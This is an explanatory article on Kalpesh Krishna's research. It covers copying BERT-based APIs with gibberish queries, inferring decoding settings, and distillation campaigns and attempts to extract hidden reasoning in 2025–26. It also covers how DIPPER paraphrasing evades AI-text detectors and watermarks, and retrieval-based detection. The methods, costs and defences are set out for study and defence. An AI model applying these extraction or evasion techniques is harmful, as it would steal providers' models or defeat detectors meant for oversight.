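# Kalpesh Krishna's research on AI-text detection, model extraction and factual accuracy

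## Kalpesh Krishna's career and the copying of BERT models through their APIs

Kalpesh Krishna is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind who studies text generation by language models and the security of services that provide these models. His best-known work shows that paraphrasing hides AI-written text from detection tools, and proposes that companies selling language models detect such text by searching their own stored outputs. He also helped create FActScore, a measure of how accurate long answers are.

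Krishna earned a degree in electrical engineering at IIT Bombay in 2018 and finished his PhD at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in August 2023. His adviser, Mohit Iyyer, co-wrote most of his papers from those years. Underline, a website for conference talks, lists a Google PhD Fellowship from 2021. He did his work on copying models in the summer of 2019, as an intern with Google's language group in New York, and spent later summers at Google Brain, Google Research India and the Allen Institute for AI. He is now a Staff Research Scientist on the team behind Gemini, Google's family of language models, and was a core contributor to Gemini and Gemini 1.5. His latest papers include FRAMES (2025), a set of test questions for systems that look up documents before answering, and *PLANTAIN* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2025), on which he is co-senior author. *PLANTAIN* trained a reasoning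 model to show the user its plan before working out the full answer.

### Language models, APIs and detectors

A language model is a neural network that has learned the patterns of language from a very large body of text. Most current models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The system turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

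Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own machines. Customers reach it through an API, a service that takes their inputs and returns the model's outputs. Many of these models are trained in two stages. Pretraining is long and expensive and uses general text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on data for a particular task, and it needs far less data because the model has already learned a lot about language.

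A detector judges whether a language model wrote a text. Typically it computes a score, and the person running it chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI-written text but also flags more human-written text. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged. Researchers fix that rate first, often at 1%, and then report how much AI-written text the detector catches at the matching threshold. At a 1% rate, a university that checks 500 human-written essays should expect the detector to wrongly flag about five.

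### Copying a model with nonsense questions

Model extraction means training a copy of a model on the answers its API returns. Before 2019, most research on it concerned image classifiers, and the attackers in those studies generally needed some sensible data related to the task. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could copy a language system without any such data. They presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020.

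They targeted systems built on BERT, a model Google had released to the public. BERT turns a passage into a list of vectors, one per token, rather than writing text. Each vector depends on the whole passage. BERT learned to do this by filling in hidden words in a large body of ordinary prose. To build a classifier of film reviews, for example, a developer adds a small network, often a single layer, on top of BERT and fine-tunes the whole on labelled reviews. This was the standard method for language tasks in 2019, so many commercial systems could have been built on the same public model.

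The attacker could query the "victim" model *g* but not inspect it. The attacker made up inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, collected the outputs *g*(*x*₁), …, *g*(*x*ₘ), and fine-tuned a fresh public BERT on the pairs to produce the copy, *g*′. Krishna and his co-authors then scored both models on real test examples that had not been used to train the copy.

They made the inputs either by stringing together random words from a Wikipedia vocabulary or by taking real sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia. For tasks that need a two-part input, they connected the parts with a simple rule. In question answering, they built each question from random words in the paragraph, adding a word such as "what" at the start and a question mark at the end, so the questions were gibberish even when the paragraphs were real. One of the random queries was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?",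 and the victim model returned a string of equally meaningless words from the passage.

The four tasks were SST2 (judging whether a sentence is positive or negative), MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a paragraph) and BoolQ (answering a yes-or-no question from a paragraph). SQuAD results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. In the main comparison, the attacker sent as many queries as the victim had training examples.

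| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |

An attacker who had never seen a labelled review could copy a sentiment classifier for an estimated $62, and the copy scored three points lower than the original. The researchers estimated costs from Google's price list at the time. Google sold no service for tasks like MNLI, SQuAD or BoolQ, so they used the prices of its other text-analysis services.

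The method did poorly on BoolQ. A copy trained with random words never learned the task. Krishna and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: a yes or no answer carries little information about a fairly complex task, and the victim model itself performed poorly, so its answers gave a weak signal. The copy trained with Wikipedia text scored 66.8%, less than five points above the 62.1% that a program would score by always giving the more common answer. The victim beat that baseline by 14 points. Using fifty times as many queries, which cost about $516, raised the copy's score to 72.7%.

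More queries also improved the copies on the other tasks, but with quickly diminishing returns. Ten times as many queries raised the F1 score of the SQuAD copy trained on random-word queries from 79.1 to 85.8. A tenth of the original number was still enough to train a sentiment classifier with 89.6% accuracy if the attacker used Wikipedia sentences.

The researchers think nonsense queries probably work because the attacker's BERT already has a good representation of English from pretraining. So the queries only have to convey the task, for instance that the answer to a question is a stretch of the paragraph related in some way to the question's words.

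To test this, the team repeated the SQuAD attack with QANet, a question-answering network that starts from random parameters. Trained on real questions with the victim's answers, QANet reached 79.5 F1, almost the same as with the correct human answers (79.6). So it had the capacity for the task, and the victim's answers were good enough to learn from. Its score fell to 55.9 on random-word questions and 58.9 on the Wikipedia queries. The latter was a drop of about 20 points, compared with 4.5 for BERT. QANet also differs from BERT in size and design, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to anything else.

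Starting from a stronger pretrained model also produced a more accurate copy. XLNet, which is stronger than BERT, reached 89.2 F1 using the Wikipedia queries, within a point and a half of the victim, even though the victim was a BERT model. An attacker therefore has little need to know which pretrained model the victim uses.

It is less clear what information the nonsense queries convey. The researchers trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random seed. The five gave nearly the same answers to real test questions (90.4 F1 between pairs of models), but their overlap fell to 41.2 F1 on random-word questions, so much of what a victim returns for gibberish depends on chance in its training. Queries on which all five agreed made much better training data for a copy. Yet when three people answered a sample of those queries, they matched the models' answers only 22 or 23% of the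 time, compared with a 77% match to the correct answers on real questions. The people mostly picked names near words from the question, which explains some of the signal but not most of it.

The copies matched the victim's overall accuracy more closely than its individual answers. On SST2, the copy trained on random words was three points less accurate than the victim but gave a different verdict on about 7% of the sentences. On MNLI, the copy trained on Wikipedia text was eight points less accurate and differed on nearly 18%. The SQuAD copies agreed with the victim less on new queries of the kind they had trained on than on real questions, with an overlap of only 59.2 F1 for the Wikipedia copy and 50.5 for the random-word copy. An attacker therefore gets a model of similar quality that makes its own mistakes. That is enough for someone who wants to avoid development costs, but less useful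 to someone who wants to study the copy to find the original's particular errors.

### Defences against copying

An obvious precaution is for the API to return only a classifier's top label, rather than a probability for each label. Krishna and colleagues found that this barely reduced the copies' accuracy. The sentiment copy made with Wikipedia text fell from 91.4% to 91.3%, and the MNLI copy from 77.8% to 77.1%. They then tested two defences that leave the victim model unchanged.

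Membership classification is meant to spot queries that no real customer would send. The researchers trained a classifier to tell genuine inputs from the Wikipedia-based fakes, using the victim model's internal signals, and had the API return a random answer to anything that looked fake. On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake inputs, the classifier was right 99.3% of the time for MNLI and 98.8% for SQuAD. It did as well on random words, which it had not seen in training. Its accuracy dropped to 87.4% on MNLI examples with shuffled words.

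Those figures somewhat overstate how well the defence would work in practice. Nearly all the traffic of a real API comes from honest customers, so even a 1% error rate on genuine queries would spoil many more answers than a test with equal numbers of genuine and attack queries suggests. Customers also send unusual text for good reasons. The defence fails when the attacker can easily collect real queries, such as short film reviews, because there is no unusual text to detect.

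An API watermark is a small set of deliberately wrong answers that the provider stores so that it can later recognise a copy by how often it repeats them. (A text watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that helps a detector.) The team falsified 0.1% of answers, or about 390 queries for MNLI and 90 for SQuAD. An ordinary MNLI copy gave the falsified answer to 2.8% of those queries. A copy trained on watermarked output did so for 52.8% after three passes over the data and 87.2% after ten, while its accuracy on real examples fell by at most one point.

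On SQuAD, the copy needed more training to learn the watermark. It reproduced only 5.7% of the planted answers exactly after three passes through the training data, and 74.7% after ten. A copy without the watermark reproduced none of them, so even 5.7% would be evidence of copying, but that evidence would rest on a handful of matches.

A watermark can prove theft but cannot prevent it, and it can prove theft only if the thief puts the copy where the provider can query it. More fundamentally, the paper acknowledges that an attacker who expects either defence can defeat it. The strong results apply to attackers who did not know about the defences.

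### Copying the settings of a text generator

The systems in the 2019 paper returned labels or short extracts. Providers of models that write text also have a decoding algorithm to protect, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. It may always take the likeliest token or draw at random from the top few. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, showed that a customer can infer the procedure and its settings from an API's output, for between $0.80 and $40 across four versions of GPT-3. Ali Naseh led the work, which won a Distinguished Paper Award at the security conference CCS. Good settings are expensive to find because people have to read and rate the results; in the paper's example, comparing nine configurations costs $63,000. The attack assumes that the customer can learn the probabilities the underlying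 model assigns to its top tokens, and the researchers tested it on their own set-ups, not a company's live product. They also tried a defence that threw off the inferred settings by about 0.1 on average, for settings that mostly lie between 0 and 1, with little loss of text quality.

### Copying large models in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now mostly discuss this subject as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that laboratories use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but they object when competitors distill those models without permission.

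In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's total is smaller than the 392,702 queries used to copy the MNLI model in 2019, but the comparison is loose because an MNLI query returns one of three labels, while an exchange with Claude can return pages of code or worked reasoning.

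The US government repeated the accusation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a White House memorandum of 23 April that found foreign entities, mainly in China, engaged in deliberate copying on an industrial scale. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024 and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

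That last claim goes further than the agencies' evidence for it, which is mainly the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Traffic cannot show how much copied answers contributed to a finished model. Measuring that would require training the same model without them. Krishna's team could make that sort of comparison with BERT, but outsiders cannot make it with DeepSeek's models. Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists as copied in that period include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

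The agencies recommend, among other things, that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. This is similar to the 2019 defence in which the API gives random answers to suspicious queries, and it carries the same risk for honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspects.

On 30 September OpenAI said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators of one campaign had sought its models' protected reasoning, the working that a model produces before it answers and that users do not normally see in full. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, and 15,000 suspicious users by the time OpenAI shut the campaign down on 28 July. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI but, as CyberScoop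 points out, published no technical evidence, citing security reasons. Anthropic had at least described the kinds of evidence behind its own attributions, such as network addresses and account metadata.

OpenAI returned to the subject on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which presents copying as a safety problem because a copy may acquire dangerous abilities, such as computer hacking, without the original developer's safeguards. By then the company was banning thousands of linked accounts a week, and in some weeks tens of thousands, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

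The November statement also describes an experiment relevant to Krishna's early results. OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on a stronger model's exact reasoning, and others on the summaries and final answers that users see. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Hiding a large model's reasoning therefore seems to make copies of it worse, whereas hiding a classifier's probabilities made almost no difference in 2019, presumably because the reasoning contains much that the answer leaves out.

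OpenAI reports progress in keeping its models' reasoning hidden. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI designed both the safeguards and the attacks, so the lower figure is little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against outsiders with time to adapt, whom both of the 2019 defences failed to stop. O’Shei, a software blogger, objects to the policy because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong. Hiding it from copiers, on this view, also deprives customers of a way to supervise the process.

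## How paraphrasing hides AI-written text from detectors

Krishna's attack on AI-text detectors builds on his earlier work on writing style. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) introduced STRAP, a system meant to rewrite a sentence in another style, such as Shakespeare's, without changing its meaning. One model paraphrases the sentence, which removes much of its style, and a second model adds the target style. A classifier could identify which of eleven styles a sentence came from 88.9% of the time, but only 42.5% of the time after the first model had paraphrased the sentences.

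The team tested STRAP on two standard tasks, changing how formal a sentence is and imitating Shakespeare. An output counted as a success if a classifier placed it in the right style and human judges found it a grammatical paraphrase. STRAP succeeded 41% and 47% of the time, compared with about 10% for the best earlier system.

Three years later, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) presented DIPPER, a much larger paraphraser for testing detectors. STRAP had selected training examples with large changes by measuring how many words differed between a text and its paraphrase, and how far the shared words had moved. DIPPER turned these two measures into adjustable settings.

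### What the detectors measure

The team tested DIPPER against a text watermark, a statistical test named DetectGPT, and tools that include a trained classifier from OpenAI.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) designed the watermark, which only the company running the model can add. Before the model chooses each token, a secret rule randomly divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the logits of the green tokens are raised slightly. The division depends on the preceding token, so it changes at every step. The text reads normally but contains more green tokens than chance would produce. A detector that has the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

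Suppose half of the vocabulary is green at each step and a text has 200 tokens. A human writer would use about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. The detector computes *z*, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds 100. If the watermarked text has 140 green tokens, *z* is 40 / 7.07 = 5.7, far above the 2.33 needed at a 1% false positive rate.

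Now suppose another model paraphrases the text, and only 60 of the 200 tokens are unchanged and still follow the same token. About 70% of those 60, or 42, are still green. About half of the other 140 are green by chance, which adds 70. The total is 112, so *z* falls to 1.7 and the text passes as human. The paraphrasing model must not be watermarked, because it would then add a new watermark to the text.

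Longer texts are harder to hide, because *z* grows with the square root of the length. With the same 56% share of green tokens, a text of about 380 tokens would cross the threshold.

DetectGPT, by Mitchell and colleagues (2023), needs no cooperation from the provider. It relies on the fact that language models tend to write text to which they assign a higher probability than to close variants. DetectGPT makes many slightly altered versions of a passage and subtracts their average log-probability from that of the original. The gap is usually larger for AI-written text than for human writing. A paraphrase contains another model's word choices, so the gap tends to shrink.

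A trained classifier learns to tell AI-written text from human writing using labelled examples. OpenAI fine-tuned one of its GPT models on the output of 34 language models and on human writing from Wikipedia, other web pages and its own collection. It withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Krishna's team tested this classifier and GPTZero, a commercial detector.

### DIPPER and the attack results

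DIPPER has 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Krishna and his co-authors built it by fine-tuning T5-XXL, a public Google model, on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. Two translators of the same French paragraph express its content in different words and often divide the sentences differently, so their versions are long paraphrases written by people. The researchers shuffled the sentences in one passage of each pair so that the model also learned to reorder content.

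Most earlier paraphrasers worked on one sentence at a time. DIPPER can rewrite several together and uses the surrounding text as context. At the strongest settings, GPT-3.5 assigned a higher probability to DIPPER's output than to the output of a version without this context in 71% of cases.

For the attacks, the team generated 300-token texts with GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), OPT-13B (13 billion) and GPT-3.5 (175 billion). The models either continued Wikipedia passages or wrote long answers to questions. DIPPER paraphrased each text once. The table shows detection rates for GPT2-XL's Wikipedia continuations at a 1% false positive rate.

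| Text | Watermark | DetectGPT | OpenAI classifier | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 70.3% | 21.6% | 13.9% |
| About 20% word change | 97.1% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 9.1% |
| About 40% word change | 85.8% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| About 60% word change | 68.9% | 8.7% | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| About 60% word change, with reordering | 57.2% | 4.6% | 14.8% | 1.2% |

DetectGPT lost more than half of its detections at the mildest paraphrasing setting. Watermark detection was much less affected and still caught more than half of the texts at the strongest setting. OpenAI's classifier and GPTZero had caught so few of the original texts that paraphrasing could not reduce their detections by much.

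The results for larger models are less clear. The watermark's detection rate fell to 52.8% on OPT-13B's continuations, about as far as on GPT2-XL's, but DetectGPT had caught only 14.3% of them before paraphrasing. The team did not test the watermark on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's classifier caught 40.5% of GPT-3.5's long answers before paraphrasing and 38.1% after, and at milder paraphrasing settings it caught slightly more paraphrases than originals.

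DetectGPT detected almost no GPT-3.5 text at a 1% false positive rate, so the researchers tested it at 20% instead. At that rate, paraphrasing cut its detection rate from 67.0% to 14.0% on a sample of 100 answers. Random flagging would have caught 20%, so DetectGPT rated the paraphrases as more human than actual human writing. But no school could accept a 20% false positive rate, so this result has little bearing on practical use. The paper's claim that paraphrasing evades detectors is strongest for DetectGPT on GPT2-XL and much weaker for OpenAI's classifier.

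Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which GPT2-XL wrote 1,000 and students wrote 9,000. At the rates in the table, DetectGPT correctly flags 703 AI essays and wrongly flags 90 human ones, so about 11% of the accused students are innocent. If the cheating students all paraphrase at the strongest setting, it flags only 46 AI essays and the same 90 human ones, so about two thirds of the accused are innocent. By 2023 a student would more likely have used a model like GPT-3.5, on which DetectGPT was close to useless even without paraphrasing.

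### Whether the meaning survived

Paraphrasing is of little use for evading detection if it ruins the text, so Krishna and colleagues first measured how similar the paraphrases were to the originals. They used a model that turns each passage into a vector and compares the vectors. Different translations of the same paragraph score 0.76 on average, and random paragraphs from the same book score 0.09. Between 88% and 99% of DIPPER's paraphrases scored above 0.76, depending on the source model, task and setting. This shows that the paraphrases kept to the subject and most of the content, but the score can stay high even when a date or a name changes.

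Three English teachers or editors used a five-point scale to rate how well 60 paraphrases preserved the meaning of the originals, and 81% of their ratings were 4 or 5. A 4 meant that most of the information survived but some minor factual details differed. The share of 4s and 5s fell from 95% at the mildest word-change setting to 70% at the highest, where only 28% of ratings were 5s. DIPPER sometimes changed invented names, such as those of video game moves, or left content out.

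None of those 60 paraphrases used reordering, so the study does not cover the setting that produced the lowest detection rates. But the attack also works without reordering. At 60% word change alone, DetectGPT caught only 8.7% of GPT2-XL's texts. Paraphrasing at that level does make the text less accurate, and a student who did not check the result could hand in new mistakes.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

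Commercial detectors are now very accurate on AI-written text that nobody has tried to disguise. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared 1,992 human passages with matching passages from each of four AI models. The best detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of AI passages in any combination of genre and model.

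Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing and on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 4%. Of the 297 AI passages written from a basic prompt, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two. When the models imitated a particular author from five samples, each detector missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

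Paraphrasing still defeats some detectors, but the best ones withstand an ordinary paraphrase. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) compared detection software with five people who often used language models for writing or editing. Karpinska and Iyyer had also worked on DIPPER. The researchers showed the five people 300 articles, half of them written by AI. In one round, the AI articles had been paraphrased. In another, OpenAI's o1-pro had "humanized" them, which means it wrote them to pass for human work.

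| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five people | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 23.3% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 6.7% |

Fast-DetectGPT is a faster successor to DetectGPT, and Binoculars compares two related language models' scores for a text. Each figure is based on only 30 AI articles, and false positive rates ranged from 0 to 7%, but the differences on the humanized articles are too large to be due to chance.

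Voting together, the five people misjudged one article in 300. They noticed words common in AI text, such as "testament" and "crucial", along with formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, which paraphrasing did not fully remove. Four less experienced people, who seldom used language models or never used them for writing, flagged human and AI articles about equally often. One of the five experienced people caught none of the humanized articles, so the method depends on a vote. At $2 per person, a panel of five costs about $10 per article, which might be reasonable for a disputed thesis but not for every essay.

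DIPPER has become a weaker attack. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tried it on nine detectors at a 1% false positive rate. All nine caught fewer texts after paraphrasing, but the share Binoculars caught fell only from 74% to 68%. Newer evasion methods, which train or design a rewriting model to get past detectors, still work much better than a single general-purpose paraphrase.

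The choice of rewriting model also matters. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), GPT-5 paraphrased its own text, and every detection method tested lost more than 10 points of AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI-written text above a random human-written one. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) found a more modest loss with smaller open models. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91% and 94% of the original AI text at a 1% false positive rate, and 78% and 83% after the same model had rewritten it.

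The two detectors did far worse on human-written text that a model had rewritten, catching 31% and 15% of it. Missing such text is a failure for some purposes but not others, since the ideas are the person's and only the wording is the model's. A university that allows students to polish their English with AI, for example, would not want a detector to flag it.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* that commercial detectors can often flag human writing that AI has only polished. They had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published research abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64% of the results for abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% for those from 2023–25. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the unaltered 2013–15 abstracts. The researchers then ran all the AI versions, including abstracts Gemini had written from scratch, through Undetectable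 AI, a commercial humanizer. Both detectors missed about 96% or more of the results, although Pangram had earlier caught nearly all the abstracts written from scratch. An author who openly uses AI for polishing can therefore run a greater risk of being flagged than one who has AI write the whole text and then disguises it.

That figure may not hold for other texts or versions of the software. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to a different humanizer, StealthGPT. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed October 2026 results from a public ranking of 11 humanizers. On average, seven commercial detectors gave Undetectable AI's output a 13% probability of being human, compared with 96% for the most evasive tool. Undetectable AI had fooled both detectors on research abstracts, but the ranking used a mix of essays, news, emails and marketing copy.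 The two tests also differed in their detectors and probably their settings, and nobody has established which of these differences explain the results.

The rewriting also damages facts, as DIPPER's sometimes did. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted passages survived. Each of the 11 tools altered at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most changes were to quoted passages, many of which were sample phrases rather than real speech. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%. Only 20 documents per tool qualified, so the ranking of the tools is uncertain, but anyone who uses one without checking the result risks publishing an error.

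The same researchers had GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rewrite recent US government prose in a polished AI style. More often than not, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT rated the human originals as more machine-like than the rewrites, with AUROCs below 40%. So the free detectors that researchers use most can fail on current models even without a humanizer.

Detection rates for watermarked text after paraphrasing vary widely between tests. *BiMark* (2025) reports that after light rewriting with DIPPER, SynthID, Google's watermark, was still detected in 97% of 300-token texts but in only 50% of 50-token texts. The green-list watermark did worse, at 67% and 13%. Yet *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) reports a detection rate of 3% for SynthID after DIPPER, on texts of around 500 tokens. The gap presumably reflects differences in set-up, such as how heavily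 DIPPER rewrote the text and the detection threshold. Paraphrasing also weakens watermarks tied to the meaning of the text rather than its exact words. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports that the detection rate for one such design fell from 99.3% to 43.0% after paraphrasing, at a 1% false positive rate.

The watermark's main advantage is still that it is easier to detect in longer text. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), people paraphrased watermarked text by hand, and the detector found the watermark in almost every writer's work after about 800 tokens, at a threshold that would wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000. People may keep more of the original wording than DIPPER does at its stronger settings, so a machine paraphrase of the same length could still escape detection.

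## Detecting paraphrased text with stored outputs or inserted words

DIPPER defeats detectors that look for traces in a text's wording, because paraphrasing removes many of those traces. Krishna's proposed defence looks at the content, which an attacker must mostly preserve for the text to make the same points. Only the company that runs the model can offer this defence, because it requires a record of everything the model has written.

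### Searching a provider's past outputs

In retrieval-based detection, a language model's provider saves every output in a database. When a teacher submits a suspicious essay, the provider's software finds the closest stored output and scores the match from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software reports that the model wrote the essay.

Krishna and colleagues tried two search methods. One compares vectors that represent the meaning of each text. The other, the standard method BM25, ranks stored texts by the words they share with the candidate, giving rare words more weight. The researchers then scored BM25's best match by word overlap. For example, if a 300-word essay shares 180 words with a 300-word stored output, the score is 0.6.

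They first searched databases of 3,000 texts from a single model, with DIPPER's heaviest paraphrases of answers to questions as queries. At a 1% false positive rate, BM25 detected 97.8% of the paraphrases of GPT2-XL's answers, 97.3% of OPT-13B's and 96.2% of GPT-3.5's. The green-list watermark had detected 55.8% of the GPT2-XL paraphrases, and OpenAI's classifier 38.1% of the GPT-3.5 ones.

The vector search did worse, at 85% to 88%. When the team pooled all three models' answers to the same questions, vector search caught only 75.4% of the GPT2-XL paraphrases, while BM25 still caught 95.2%. Different answers to the same question have similar meanings, so meaning alone doesn't reliably identify the source text. BM25 probably benefits from names and technical terms that a paraphraser doesn't change.

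In all these tests, the source of each paraphrase was always in the database, which is also why retrieval caught 100% of the unparaphrased texts. A real service would find nothing if the student had used another company's model.

### How the method scales

A larger database makes it more likely that a human text will resemble some stored output by chance. The service then has to raise its threshold to keep false positives at 1%, so it misses more paraphrases. The team measured this with texts from the training data of RankGen, an earlier model of Krishna's. As the database grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, BM25's detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% on book-style text and from 90.0% to 80.4% on Wikipedia-style text.

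Text length matters more. With 2 million stored texts, BM25 detected fewer than 25% of paraphrases cut to about 20 tokens. The detection rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens, so the method suits essays and articles but not short comments.

The researchers estimated that storing ChatGPT's output would take 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. They assumed 2 billion visits a month, the figure for mid-2023, and 500 tokens of output per visit. That makes 1 trillion tokens, so 5 terabytes works out to 5 bytes per token, which is reasonable for plain English text. The 500-token figure is the weak point, since many visitors ask several questions. But even a hundred times as much output would take 500 terabytes a month, and the researchers put Google's search index at over 100,000 terabytes.

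Accuracy is a more serious problem than storage. A month of ChatGPT's 2023 output would have been about 130 times larger than the largest database in the test. If detection kept falling at the same rate each time the database grew by a given factor, it would drop to about 95% on books and 63% on Wikipedia text. Outsiders cannot easily check this rough extrapolation, because collecting a billion ChatGPT answers would cost $1 million by the researchers' estimate.

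Krishna and his coauthors suggest letting teachers search only the outputs from the weeks when students were writing the assignment. At 2023 traffic, though, two weeks of output would still be nearly a billion texts. Better search methods may help more, since BM25 is decades old and nobody had tuned it for this task.

### Limits of the method and the researchers' replies

Retrieval covers only one provider's outputs at a time, and it cannot cover open-weight models, which people can download and run without anyone storing the output. Krishna and his co-authors acknowledge both limits and point out that watermarking cannot reliably cover open-weight models either, because someone who runs a model privately can leave the watermark out.

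Privacy is harder to deal with, because even a service that answers only yes or no reveals something about what other customers have generated. Someone could submit an invented letter about a named person's illness and learn from a "yes" that the model had written something similar. The paper proposes giving access only to trusted users such as teachers, limiting the number of searches and removing private details from the stored text. Limits on access would also make it harder for an attacker to keep rewriting a text until the service no longer recognises it.

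Language models sometimes reproduce human writing from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. Once a model has done so, a search of its stored outputs would attribute Lincoln's words to the model. The researchers propose searching the training data as well, and treating any text found in both as memorised.

A student could also use the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to have the incriminating output deleted. Krishna and colleagues believe that detection could qualify for the law's exceptions, such as those for legal claims and for freedom of expression and information. They also note that OpenAI kept deleted chats for 30 days to monitor for abuse, but a student could wait longer than that before handing in an essay.

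### Whether reliable detection is possible

Around the time the DIPPER paper came out, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), mostly at the University of Maryland, argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that detection would become harder as models improved. They derived a limit on any detector's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks AI-written texts above human-written ones. AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

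The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human writing. TV is the largest difference that any rule for flagging texts can achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. It ranges from 0, when the two kinds of writing are statistically identical, to 1, when they never overlap.

It follows that at a false positive rate of *x*, no detector can have a detection rate above *x* + TV, or above 1. The AUROC is the average detection rate over all values of *x* from 0 to 1, and averaging this ceiling gives

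AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. Catching 90% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The mathematics is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on TV shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and his co-authors found that TV shrank in a toy language and in estimates for GPT-2 models of increasing size, but they conceded that it is extremely difficult to measure for real text. Later chat models have a recognisable style. In a test by Russell and colleagues, the majority vote of five experienced readers was wrong on only one of 300 articles, so the TV between the AI and human articles must still have been large.

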